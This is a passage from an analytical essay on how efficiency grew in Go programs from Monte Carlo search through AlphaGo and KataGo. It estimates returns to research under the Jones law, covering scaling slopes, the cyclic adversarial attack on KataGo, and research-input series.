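The six factors multiply to about 9, far below 50. Wu suspects that 9 is too low, because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. Wu also suspects that differences in infrastructure explain part of the remaining gap. The four techniques that do not depend on Go multiply to 3.6 and the two that do to 2.6, so more than half of the measured saving, in logarithmic terms, might carry over to other problems. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions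 that the best way to divide computing between more games and longer searches differs from game to game.

### Training efficiency and playing efficiency

KataGo's 50-fold saving is a gain in training efficiency, meaning that producing a program of a given strength takes less computing power. So far, A for Go has measured playing efficiency, which counts only the computing power a finished program uses to play.

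Converting ratings into playing efficiency requires knowing how much these programs' ratings rise with compute. According to KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 Elo points, or 500 to 830 for a tenfold increase, compared with 334 for a tenfold increase in Monte Carlo programs. Self-play probably inflates both the KataGo estimate and the ratings it is applied to, so the errors partly cancel.

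When KataGo overtook ELF in 2019, it won between 239 and 254 of 400 games in each of three matches, at equal playouts or equal time. Those scores are leads of 69 to 96 Elo points, which makes KataGo only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as ELF in play, although it was 50 times as efficient in training.

KataGo's next run, from December 2019 to June 2020, gained mostly from training for much longer. The project page gives ratings for this run and the 2019 run from a single pool of test games, played at 1,200 visits per move. Between networks of the same size, 20 blocks, the rating rose from 908 to 1645. This gain of 737 points came with about the same computation per move, and amounts to an 8-fold to 30-fold gain in playing efficiency. Training also improved, and the new run passed the old run's strength in 12 to 14 days, compared with 19 for the old run. Based on the GPU counts on the page,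 the new run used about 6,700 GPU-days in total, 13 times as many as the 2019 run.

In January 2021 Wu, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, published matches in *KataGo v1.8.0* in which KataGo's opponents had far more playouts. With 800 playouts per move against ELF's 16,000, KataGo won 319 games and lost 68, an 82% win rate. Each KataGo playout took about twice as much computation, because its network had 40 blocks to ELF's 20, so KataGo used about a tenth of ELF's computing power. The win rate is worth about another one to two doublings of computing power, which brings the gain in playing efficiency over ELF to between 21-fold and 35-fold.

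| Comparison | Training compute | Playing efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2019, against ELF | 50 times less | 1.2 to 1.6 times higher |
| KataGo, June 2020, against June 2019 | 13 times more | 8 to 30 times higher |
| KataGo, January 2021, against ELF | at most 4 times less | 21 to 35 times higher |

The last column is illustrative and depends on the slope, and the training figure in the last row assumes that KataGo's GPUs were like ELF's. The table still shows that playing efficiency and training efficiency are not interchangeable. Developers can make a program play more efficiently by using more compute to train it, so a series for playing efficiency counts some training hardware as progress in software. A series for training efficiency avoids this problem, but it is of little use for programs such as Crazy Stone, which had no comparable training phase.

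AlphaGo Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee on a twelfth of the chips. If the chips were alike, the same slope implies that playing efficiency became 270 to 2,100 times as high in ten months. Using the 334 points per tenfold increase in computing measured on Monte Carlo programs would instead give about 27,000 times.

### KataGo's public run, 2020 to 2026

Since November 2020, volunteers have generated KataGo's training games. By autumn 2026, about 1,500 people had contributed 106 million games, and the project had rated more than 900 networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the latest networks at that time had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the June 2019 network.

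The run's ratings can't be used as a series for A without further work. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, a player quotes a rating of about 13,227 for an early network. This can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5185 because the two ratings come from separate pools. KataGo's networks play only one another, and they play with equal visits instead of equal time, which favours large, slow networks. The project warns that its ratings may be mildly inflated.

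The changes to the networks are easier to interpret. In January 2022 the project began to generate games with a 60-block network. A year later it released a new 18-block design that was about as strong and ran faster. A participant in the same *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* thread reported a test of 2,800 games at 400 visits per move, in which the smaller network was slightly ahead. At equal time it would have been much stronger. A 28-block network followed in May 2024. It was slower than the 18-block network but stronger even at equal time.

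Seven years after Wu's paper, Go programs were still gaining from ideas from other fields. In March 2026 a contributor trained a strong 28-block network with a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, mostly on games KataGo had already collected. In July the project released its first networks built as transformers, the design behind language models, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. Self-play used the transformers from late August, and by mid-September the developers believed that training problems were still holding these networks back.

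KataGo's search also improved. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, lightvector credits search changes with a gain of about 75 Elo points for an unchanged network. According to KataGo's *Releases*, version 1.11 (March 2022) replaced the search tree with a graph. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and a graph can store that position once and reuse the result. Gains of this size are small compared with those from new networks, but they require no extra training.

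One person can now also train a strong program from scratch. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that AI coding tools had cut the cost from millions of dollars to a few thousand in rented computing. In *AutoGo*, Jang reports a model that wins 77% of its games against KataGo's April 2026 network. A win rate alone doesn't measure efficiency, because it depends on how much each side searched.

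### How strength grows with compute on small boards

Few people can afford to train full-size Go programs hundreds of times, so researchers have measured scaling on simpler games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9.

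On each board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training compute stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. While ratings were rising, a program needed about twice its opponent's training compute to win two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

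Jones also found that training and playing compute can substitute for each other. With ten times more training, a program could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. Combined with the 500 points, this gives roughly 425 points for a tenfold increase in playing compute (500 divided by the base-10 logarithm of 15). That is above the 334 points for the Monte Carlo programs and a little below KataGo's range. It also supports the view that KataGo's long training runs reduced the search it needed to reach a given strength.

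Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength, measured as odds of winning, grew as a power of network size when training compute was plentiful, and as a power of compute when the network was the best size for its budget. Elo therefore rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, as in Hex. The exponents were nearly identical for the two games. The results imply that well-known programs of this type had networks much smaller than the best size for their budgets.

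Within the new method, then, strength increases smoothly with compute. Programs can play small-board Hex perfectly, but full-size Go may differ, because nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from perfect play.

AlphaGo gained less from running on many machines than these slopes suggest, with 180 Elo points for a tenfold increase. This is partly because simulations that run at the same time cannot use each other's results. The benchmark tool in KataGo 1.8.0 assumes that each extra search thread lowers strength by about 7 Elo points at 800 visits per move and about 2 at 5,000.

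### Programs that beat KataGo without playing well

All these ratings come from games against opponents that try to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained a program only to beat a fixed KataGo network. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that it won more than 99% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues report a win rate above 97% when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman.

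The winning method is now called the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Strong human players have learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

The attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo would normally mean a lead of about 600 Elo points. But human amateurs can beat the attacker, and KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally. No set of Elo ratings can reproduce all three results, because Elo gives each player a single number and so cannot represent a cycle. Martin Müller's win over Many Faces of Go, despite giving it a 29-stone handicap, was an earlier example of the same problem.

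Attempts to fix this weakness have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on positions taken from the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers trained specifically to beat the defended program.

The third defence used a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks were to blame, since every program known to be vulnerable used one. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new program was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits per move. The original attack still worked against it, and an adapted version of the attack beat it consistently. The weakness had persisted in stronger networks and in a different design, and ratings against normal opponents did not reveal it.

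## Research effort in Go and the returns it implies

KataGo improved for years with one main developer, while DeepMind put up to 20 people on AlphaGo. Calculating r requires measuring both efforts on one scale, and no one has published a series of research input for Go. The series below combine headcounts, lists of papers, training times and some guesses, so every r calculated from them is illustrative.

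Research input in Go can be counted in three ways. The narrowest count includes only the people working on the leading program. A wider one includes everyone who writes papers on computer Go. The widest includes everyone in deep learning and reinforcement learning, the fields that supplied AlphaGo's methods.

### People on the leading programs

Before DeepMind took up Go, most of the strongest programs had one or two authors. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Go* page lists two authors for the 2009 paper on Fuego. Three people is a reasonable estimate for the team behind the leading program in any year up to 2014.

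Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, taking the lower number from a remark by David Silver in a video and the higher one from the number of authors on DeepMind's paper. Silver told IT Brew (*Where does AlphaGo go now*, 2025) that the team spent about two years on the project before the match against Lee Sedol. That makes 30 to 40 person-years if everyone worked on it from the start, and fewer if some joined later. The team stayed about the same size afterwards. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) lists 17 authors for the AlphaGo Zero paper, including Fan Hui, whom DeepMind had hired after AlphaGo beat him.

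After 2017 DeepMind moved on to other problems, and open-source developers took over. Wu did most of the work on KataGo. The 1,500 volunteers who generate its training games contribute computer time rather than research. Three people is again a reasonable estimate of the research effort, though it leaves out the teams behind ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and PhoenixGo.

A headcount doesn't account for working hours. DeepMind's researchers worked on Go as their job, while some of the earlier programmers may have worked on it in their spare time. If so, effort rose by more than the headcount did, and r is lower than a headcount implies.

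### Authors of Go papers and AI papers

The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Bibliography* lists papers up to about 2008. Its entries for the first part of the alphabet, Abramson to Enzenberger, average about nine a year for both 1995 to 2000 and 2001 to 2007. The rate of publication on Go therefore seems to have been roughly constant in the decade around the invention of Monte Carlo tree search.

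It is harder to say how fast it grew after that. Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *AAAI-14 Games Tutorial List of Publications*, report that an online bibliography of Monte Carlo tree search held 360 publications by July 2014. If the yearly number rose in a straight line from zero at the start of 2006, it had reached about 85 by then. But many of these papers are about other games. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013) write in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that the method began in computer Go and soon spread to games that lack a reliable scoring formula. A moderate guess is that the number of Go authors doubled between 2006 and 2014. There is even less evidence for later years, so the calculations below assume that the number doubled again by the end of 2017 and then stayed constant.

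No yearly count of authors in deep learning and reinforcement learning is available either. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, sorted 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024 into five subfields, none of which is deep learning or reinforcement learning. A rough substitute is the growth of computer science as a whole. In *D3* (2022), a dataset of about 6 million papers by 2.9 million authors, publications grew by an average of 15.12% a year.

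This growth rate is probably too low for AI. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Including that rise brings the growth rate to about 20% a year, which would lower every r based on AI papers by about a fifth. Deep learning alone very likely grew even faster between 2012 and 2017.

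The table shows the resulting series. The running totals start in 1990, when little had been recorded about Go programs, and affect one of the two estimators below.

| Input | Start of 2006 | Start of 2014 | End of 2017 | End of 2020 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on the leading program | 3 | 3 | 20 | 3 | Brundage for the 20, estimates for the rest |
| Total person-years since 1990 | 48 | 72 | 142 | 151 | 20 people for three and a half years at DeepMind |
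| Authors of Go papers (2006 = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Assumed doublings |
| Total since 1990, in years of 2006 effort | 16 | 27.5 | 39 | 51 | Constant before 2006, as in the Alberta list |
| Authors of AI papers (2006 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 15.12% a year, from *D3* |

### Computing power as a research input

The compute slope already removes the effect of faster machines during play. But developers also use chips to train networks and test changes, and those chips are part of research effort, like a laboratory's equipment.

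*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* treats labour as roughly constant compared with the growth of computing power. Its example is the American weather agency, whose staff shrank from nearly 13,000 to 11,000 between 1997 and 2015. In Go, the leading team grew about sevenfold when DeepMind entered the field, but computing power grew much more.

Clark and Storkey trained their 2014 network for about four GPU-days. A year later Darkforest took 56, and AlphaGo took about 1,450. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo's self-play stage took one day on 50 GPUs, but the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* give a week, which would raise the total to 1,750. In late 2017 AlphaZero's main Go run used 41 TPU-years, or about 15,000 chip-days. Training runs grew roughly 3,700-fold in chip-days over three years, doubling about every three months. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post about an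 analysis by OpenAI, gives a similar doubling time of 3.5 months for the largest AI projects since 2012.

These figures count chips, not dollars, and a TPU does more computation than a 2014 GPU. They also cover only the final training runs, not the earlier experiments and failed attempts. Even so, an input series based only on people clearly leaves out the part of the effort that grew fastest.

### Brundage's case for adjusting AlphaGo

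In February 2016, a month after DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui, Brundage argued that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how much progress AlphaGo represented.

He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, while AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920. In his view, comparing that version with Crazy Stone mixes the record of small teams using modest machines with that of large teams using enormous ones. He also pointed out that AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

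To see how far hardware alone could take AlphaGo, Brundage extended the trend in DeepMind's tests from two seconds to about five minutes of computing per move. The extrapolation reached around 3500 Elo, roughly Lee Sedol's level. The slope at the top of DeepMind's tests gives nearly the same result. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, so at 180 points per tenfold increase, the largest version would gain about 390 points, rising from 3168 to about 3560.

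He noted that DeepMind had gathered a large set of human games from KGS, and that nobody could say how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on them until someone trained a program by self-play alone.

Brundage's argument about effort bears most directly on r. AlphaGo's team was far larger than any other in computer Go, and closer in scale to the IBM teams behind Deep Blue and Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Some members, such as Silver and Aja Huang, had worked on Go programs for years. Brundage argued that people should expect progress when a large group of top experts works on a problem, and concluded that the result was slightly less significant than it looked. He thought it unclear whether AlphaGo had beaten a trend adjusted for these factors, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

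His points about hardware and data are somewhat weaker now. On one machine with eight GPUs, AlphaGo kept about four fifths of its lead over Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo Zero later trained without human games. The argument about effort still holds, and r gives a numerical way to adjust for it. If a much larger team explains the gain, r should be no higher for AlphaGo than for the years before it.

### Research that others did

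Besides networks from image recognition, AlphaGo's developers used computing power and software that counts of Go researchers leave out. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) says that training took "a huge amount of compute power", which the team got from Google's cloud service, and that open-source tools such as TensorFlow made it practical to spread the work over many chips. One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and algorithmic search, although Maddison and colleagues had combined the two a year earlier.

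Outside contributions often complicate estimates of returns to research. Erdil and colleagues recount that the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors considered using the falling price of light as a case, but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they could not construct a research series that covered all of that work.

Ho and Whitfill had the same problem with language models in 2025. They tried measuring input by the number of papers on natural language processing, which misses ideas from computer vision, and by a combination of staff and computing at OpenAI, which misses research by universities and other companies. Adding all the papers on computer vision would not solve the problem, because most are unrelated to language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect the true r is higher than their estimates, because research outside the leading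 companies has grown more slowly.

The mismatch is greater in Go, because Go programs drew on image recognition research that would have gone ahead if no one had played Go. Counting only Go researchers credits them with other people's results, which makes r too high. Counting all AI researchers includes many thousands who contributed nothing to Go, and no count in between is clearly right.

### Effort that follows success

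The Jones law explains progress by effort, but progress also attracts effort. In December 2014 Maddison and three coauthors reported a network that, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, matched a search program that simulated a million positions per move. Two of the four worked at DeepMind, where the AlphaGo project had started earlier that year by Silver's account. Brundage reports that game AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Brundage also suggests that the project may have become worth undertaking only then because of recent hardware.

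DeepMind therefore probably committed so many people because the approach looked promising, although none of these accounts gives the company's reasons. If so, the gain between 2014 and 2017 does not show what 20 people would have achieved in an ordinary year. The same team in 2004, without fast GPUs or deep convolutional networks, would have achieved much less with the same effort. In terms of the law, θ was unusually high when I rose, so a calculation that holds θ fixed attributes the whole gain to I.

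The wider counts are distorted in the opposite direction. Success attracts researchers, so the input grows partly because of the output. Lu and colleagues followed 3.7 million computer scientists and found 918,862 changes of subfield, 53.8% of them into AI. Researchers who arrived after AlphaGo could not have helped build it, and counting them makes input growth look faster and r lower in the years that follow.

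Lu and colleagues also question headcounts as a measure of research effort. They measured how unevenly papers are spread over topics and found that concentration barely changed until 2017, then rose 27% within eight years. They argue that a large group that converges on one approach explores far fewer directions than its size suggests. In the Jones law, this would appear as a λ below 1.

### Two ways to calculate r

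Over a period from time 1 to time 2, the naive estimate is

r = ln(A₂/A₁) / ln(I₂/I₁)

At a slope of 334 points, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone corresponds to a 75-fold to 750-fold gain in efficiency, depending on how the GPUs are counted, and 300-fold is a reasonable value in between. If the leading team grew from 3 people to 20, r is ln 300 / ln(20/3) = 5.70/1.90, or about 3.0. If research input only doubled, r is 5.70/0.69, or about 8.2.

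The estimate of r depends on how people are counted. If the three earlier programmers worked half time, their effort was equal to that of 1.5 full-time people, and r is 2.2. If the count includes everyone working on a strong program, perhaps a dozen people before DeepMind and 32 including its team, r is 5.8.

The naive estimate looks only at input at the start and end of a period. The other estimator adds up all the effort so far, and it follows from solving the Jones law. Multiplying both sides of the law by A^β and integrating over time gives

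(A₂^β − A₁^β)/β = θ ∫ I^λ dt

where the integral runs from time 1 to time 2. Erdil and colleagues use this solution in their own estimates. If λ is 1, the integral is simply the effort spent, in person-years for example. Let C be the effort since some early date when the software was so poor that A^β was close to zero. Then A₁^β = βθC₁ and A₂^β = βθC₂. Dividing one by the other removes θ, and taking logarithms gives

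r = 1/β ≈ ln(A₂/A₁) / ln(C₂/C₁)

This version works for a team that never grows, for which the naive estimate of r is infinite. If β and λ are both 1 and such a team starts from almost nothing, total effort and efficiency both double between year 10 and year 20, so r correctly comes out at 1.

Its weak point is the early date. Erdil and colleagues note that few fields have followed one law since the distant past, and that it is hard to know how far back to start without already knowing β. The date stops mattering when input has grown at a steady rate for a long time. Total effort then grows at the same rate as yearly effort, and the two estimators agree. The AI papers series has grown this way, so the table below gives only one value for it.

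### The results

The efficiency gains come from the comparisons in the Go record and are about as uncertain as the inputs. The figure for 2006 to 2014 is Zen's 360-fold gain between 2009 and 2012. The true figure may be higher because this one omits the gains from 2006 to 2009, though the best programs hardly improved from 2012 to 2014. The period starts after the switch to Monte Carlo tree search because the gain across that switch has no finite value.

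The gain for 2014 to 2017 is the product of two steps. The first, from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo, is the 300-fold gain already used. The second is from the version that beat Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero, which was rated 2,041 points higher. At KataGo's slope of 500 to 830 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is a gain of 290- to 12,000-fold on equal hardware. AlphaGo Zero also ran on a twelfth as many chips, if AlphaGo's earlier GPU cluster was about as powerful as the 48 TPUs that played Lee Sedol. This raises the second gain to between 3,500- and 145,000-fold, with a middle value of about 22,000. The total gain is then about 7 million-fold.

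For the years after 2017, the estimated efficiency gain is 27-fold, taken from the middle of KataGo's 21- to 35-fold advantage over ELF OpenGo in January 2021. This assumes that ELF was as efficient as AlphaGo Zero, which nobody has tested.

| Period | Efficiency gain | Leading program, naive | Leading program, cumulative | Go papers, naive | Go papers, cumulative | AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
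| 2006 to 2014 | 360 | none | 14.5 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| 2014 to 2017 | 7 million | 8.3 | 23 | 23 | 45 | 28 |
| 2018 to 2020 | 27 | −1.7 | 54 | none | 12 | 7.8 |
| 2006 to 2020 | 68 billion | none | 22 | 18 | 21 | 12 |

"None" means that input was the same at the start and end of the period, so the naive estimate would divide by zero. This happens for the leading program even over the whole 15 years, because its team is back to three people by the end.

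The negative value is more clearly wrong. After 2017 DeepMind left and the leading team shrank from 20 people to about 3, but efficiency kept rising, so the naive estimate implies that fewer researchers make more progress. The estimate fails because progress depends on the amount of effort, and three people still do research even if there were 20 the year before.

Using cumulative effort avoids the negative value but gives an r of 54. By the end of 2017 the leading teams had put in about 142 person-years, and three people working on KataGo for three years added only 9. If r were 3, that would have made Go programs about 20% more efficient, but KataGo's gain was 27-fold. Counting ten people a year instead of three lowers r only to 17. KataGo evidently benefited from things that a count of its developers leaves out, such as published research by DeepMind and others, new network designs and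 large amounts of donated computing.

All the positive values in the table are above 3.54, the highest published estimate of r for any kind of software. If these values were accurate, Go would have by far the highest returns to research on record. More likely, the headcounts leave out much of the research input.

### Sensitivity to period, input and slope

The estimate of r depends most on the period chosen. With AI papers as the input, r is 5.2 for 2006 to 2014, 28 for 2014 to 2017 and 7.8 after that. The four years from 2014 to 2017 account for 63% of the total efficiency gain in logarithmic terms, so using only those years gives more than twice the r of the full span.

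The choice of input measure matters almost as much. For 2014 to 2017, the naive estimate of r rises from 8.3 for the leading team to 28 for AI papers, because the number of papers grew much more slowly than the team. Ho and Whitfill expected this effect from broadening an input measure. But a wider count does not always give a higher r. For 2006 to 2014, AI papers give the lowest value, because the leading programs' teams stayed the same size while the rest of computer science expanded.

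The cumulative estimates also depend on when counting starts. Most of the work on hand-written programs was of little use to the new method, so one could argue for starting in 2003, when Bouzy and Helmstetter revived the use of random games. With the leading team as input, r then falls from 14.5 to 4.5 for 2006 to 2014, and from 23 to 14 for 2014 to 2017. The choice of λ matters much less. With Stockfish's fitted value of 0.39 instead of 1, the estimate for 2014 to 2017 stays at 23.

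Changing the compute slope or the conversion from ranks to points shifts the results moderately. For 2006 to 2014, a slope of 246 instead of 334 raises the efficiency gain from 360-fold to about 5,900-fold, and raises r with AI papers as input from 5.2 to 7.7. If Zen gained only one rank a year, as Grace estimated, the efficiency gain is 16-fold and r is 2.5. For 2014 to 2017, the figures above combine to give an efficiency gain between about 60,000-fold and 110 million-fold. The low figure uses the 17-fold slowdown that would have cancelled AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. With the leading team as input, these two gains give naive estimates of r of 5.8 and 9.8. Because r depends on the logarithm of the efficiency gain, even very large errors in efficiency have a limited effect on it.

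Including computing power changes r far more than any of these corrections do. If the 3,700-fold growth in training runs is the only input, r for 2014 to 2017 is 15.8/8.2, or about 1.9. Ho and Whitfill's weights for language models, two thirds for computing and one third for staff, give 2.6 if only the leading team counts as staff. Both values are within the range of published estimates for other software.

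Training runs also shrank after 2017, so the naive estimate fails for computing too. KataGo's run of 2019 to 2020 took about 6,700 GPU-days, less than half of AlphaZero's chip-days. But the cumulative total kept growing. It was about 16,500 chip-days at the end of 2017, and ELF OpenGo then added about 27,000 and KataGo about 7,200. With the total as input, r for 2018 to 2020 is 2.9, compared with 54 for the leading team. Adding the runs behind Leela Zero and PhoenixGo would lower r further.

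These lower values may partly reflect longer training, which raises playing efficiency without any new idea. If Go behaves like Hex, where ten times more training cut the search a program needed 15-fold, more training alone would give an r of about 1.2.

The same relationship can be used to roughly separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. A 3,700-fold increase in training would produce about a 16,000-fold gain in playing efficiency. The total gain between 2014 and 2017 was 7 million-fold, which leaves about 440-fold for better methods. The leading team grew from 3 people to 20, so the naive r for those methods is 3.2, close to the 3.0 for AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. If the input is AI papers instead of team size, r is still 11.

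## Whether a law with fixed parameters can describe a paradigm jump

The estimates of r for Go differ several-fold between periods, even with the same measure of research input. Poor input data may explain part of this spread. It is also possible that no Jones law with fixed parameters describes the Go record at all. The argument that none does has four premises:

1. In the Jones law, the growth rate of efficiency depends only on the level reached, A, and the effort at that moment, I.
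2. θ, β and λ never change, β is positive and λ is at most 1. Growth can then speed up only if effort rises, and by no larger a factor than effort.
3. The strength of the best public program shows the level of A.
4. In Go, growth sped up by a larger factor than effort did.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on the years compared and the measure of research input. From March 2012 to October 2015, the best programs without neural networks gained almost nothing. Then AlphaGo appeared, about 300 times as efficient as Crazy Stone, and no plausible rise in effort matches that. Over longer periods the contrast is milder. Efficiency grew 360-fold in the eight years to 2014 and 7 million-fold in the next four, so its continuous growth rate was 5.3 times as high in the later period. Researchers published a little over twice as many AI papers a year in the later period, so premise 4 holds if input is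 measured by papers, but it fails if input is measured by the size of the leading team, which grew 6.7-fold.

If the leading team is the input and λ is 1, one fixed law with a β of about 0.008 and an r of about 130 fits both periods exactly. A β that low would mean that ideas hardly get harder to find as a field advances. The same law gives a sevenfold gain for 2018 to 2020, but the estimated gain was 27-fold.

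Most people who want to keep the Jones law would rather give up one of the other premises. They can add luck to premise 1, let the parameters change, or deny that the public record shows all the progress. Economists' models of research as random search suggest where the luck might come from.

### Rare large noise

The best-documented jump in a game-playing program happened in chess. Stockfish used to score positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand and tuned with test games. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network for this. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions and kept the standard chess search. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the next version about 130 Elo points above the previous one. By Erdil and colleagues' conversion, this is a 2.5-fold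 gain in efficiency, or about two years of Stockfish's average progress, which is too small for a paradigm jump as defined here.

Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to the whole series, including the jump, by replacing the smooth law with a random process that follows it on average. Over any short period, A^β gains a steady amount plus a random amount, and both are larger when effort is high for the level reached. They drew the random amounts from a family of heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large values are much more common than under a bell curve, and allowed big jumps only upwards. A parameter α, between 0 and 2, sets how heavy the tail is. At α = 2, the distribution is a bell curve and there are no jumps. Below 2, the chance of a jump larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α).

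The best fit has β = 0.476 (standard error 0.066), λ = 0.392 (0.079) and r = 0.825 (0.15). This r is about a third of the naive estimate. Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than its estimates for other software because the chess data are the best.

When Erdil and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate other possible histories of Stockfish, jumps like the one in 2020 occurred but were rather uncommon.

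They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and checked how well it predicted the rest. The fitted model gave the later data about 16 times the probability that a version with λ = 0 did, which is modest evidence that effort matters. But they chose the 80% cut so that the jump would fall in the first part. When the jump was left out of the fitting data, α came out close to 2, and the comparison depended on which version happened to leave more room for a jump. An analyst who had fitted this model to chess before 2020 would have concluded that such jumps practically never happen.

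The model's noise can be specified so that each unit of effort has its own luck, or so that all the effort spent at one moment shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice substantially changes the estimates of β, λ and r. They also did not correct for the possibility that volunteers ran more tests when Stockfish looked promising.

Luck of this kind would have to be far more extreme to explain Go than to explain chess. In the model's unit, A^β, the chess jump was a rise of 54%. With the same β, AlphaGo's 300-fold lead is a rise of about 1,400%, which is 26 times as large. If α were 1.5, a jump that size would be about 130 times as rare as the one in chess. Luck in the model is also independent from one moment to the next, and a higher A makes further gains harder, so large gains should become rarer after a jump. But ten months after the match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo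 Master was 270 to 2,100 times as efficient as the version that had played in it.

### New methods with new parameters

A new method may make new easy gains available. In the Jones law, this would appear as a change in the parameters, most simply a rise in θ. The pace of progress after a jump is a test of whether the parameters changed.

The growth rate is g = θ A^(−β) I^λ. If a jump multiplies A by J while effort and the parameters stay the same, the new growth rate is

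g′ = θ (JA)^(−β) I^λ = J^(−β) g

Growth therefore slows by a factor of J^β. For a 1,000-fold jump and the β from chess, the factor is 1,000^0.476, or about 27. A field that used to improve by 50% a year would improve by about 1.5% a year until effort rose.

A figure of one thousand slightly understates the jump from Crazy Stone to the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Zen's efficiency grew about sevenfold a year between 2009 and 2012, a continuous rate of 196%. Dividing that rate by 27 gives about 7% a year. DeepMind's team was 6.7 times as large as earlier teams, which roughly doubles the rate to 15% if λ has the same value as in chess.

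Nineteen months after the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points higher than the version that played Lee and used a twelfth as many chips. If rating rises with compute as it does for KataGo, compute efficiency improved 660- to 9,400-fold over that period, or 60- to 320-fold a year. The continuous growth rate was two to three times Zen's, whereas the law with fixed parameters predicted one-thirteenth of Zen's.

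KataGo and Zen had roughly equal headcounts. Efficiency rose about 7 million-fold between the two, which with the chess β should have slowed growth 1,800-fold. But KataGo's efficiency grew about threefold a year, a continuous growth rate only 1.8 times lower than Zen's. KataGo also had outside help, so the effort was not really equal, but that help would have to account for the remaining factor of 1,000.

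These tests depend on the β from chess. If β were much smaller in Go, a law with fixed parameters could pass them. With λ = 1, matching the pace from AlphaGo Lee to Zero would require a β between 0.12 and 0.17, which corresponds to an r of 6 to 8.5. With λ at the chess value of 0.392, no positive β is low enough.

The result also depends on how research input is measured. Erdil and colleagues counted test games, which are closer to a measure of computing power than of people. Training runs in Go grew about 3,700-fold between 2014 and 2017, and 3,700^0.392 is about 25, nearly enough to cancel the 27-fold slowdown. With training compute as the input, growth from AlphaGo Lee to Zero was only two to three times faster than the fixed law allows. This is the most favourable case for a fixed law, and it is generous because it starts from Clark and Storkey's four GPU-days in 2014 and because Zen's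 growth came from years in which the leading programs had no such training runs.

In chess, where the jump was small, the law implies that growth should have slowed by about a third. The Stockfish project reports that version 13, released about half a year after version 12, was at least 35 points stronger. This is close to the program's average pace over the decade, so there is no sign of a slowdown, though a single release is weak evidence.

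A new stock of gains would also run out eventually. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two parts whose compute requirements add up, so that its overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. Suppose that A₁ is 100 and researchers improve only the other part. Raising A₂ from 1 to 1,000 raises A from about 1 to 91, but A can never exceed 100 however much A₂ improves. Progress is fast while the part researchers are improving uses most of the compute, and then it stalls. The stall in Monte Carlo programs after 2012 may have had a similar cause. Programmers had refined the playouts for years, but programs that relied on them still judged some positions poorly until DeepMind added the value network.

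If θ can change with every new method, however, the law does not predict when the next method will arrive or how much progress it will bring. It can still describe progress within one method.

### Progress outside the record

The record of the best program can leap without a leap in any method. This could happen if programs using an old method doubled in efficiency every year, while programs using a new one started far behind but improved tenfold every year.

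| Year | Old method | New method | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
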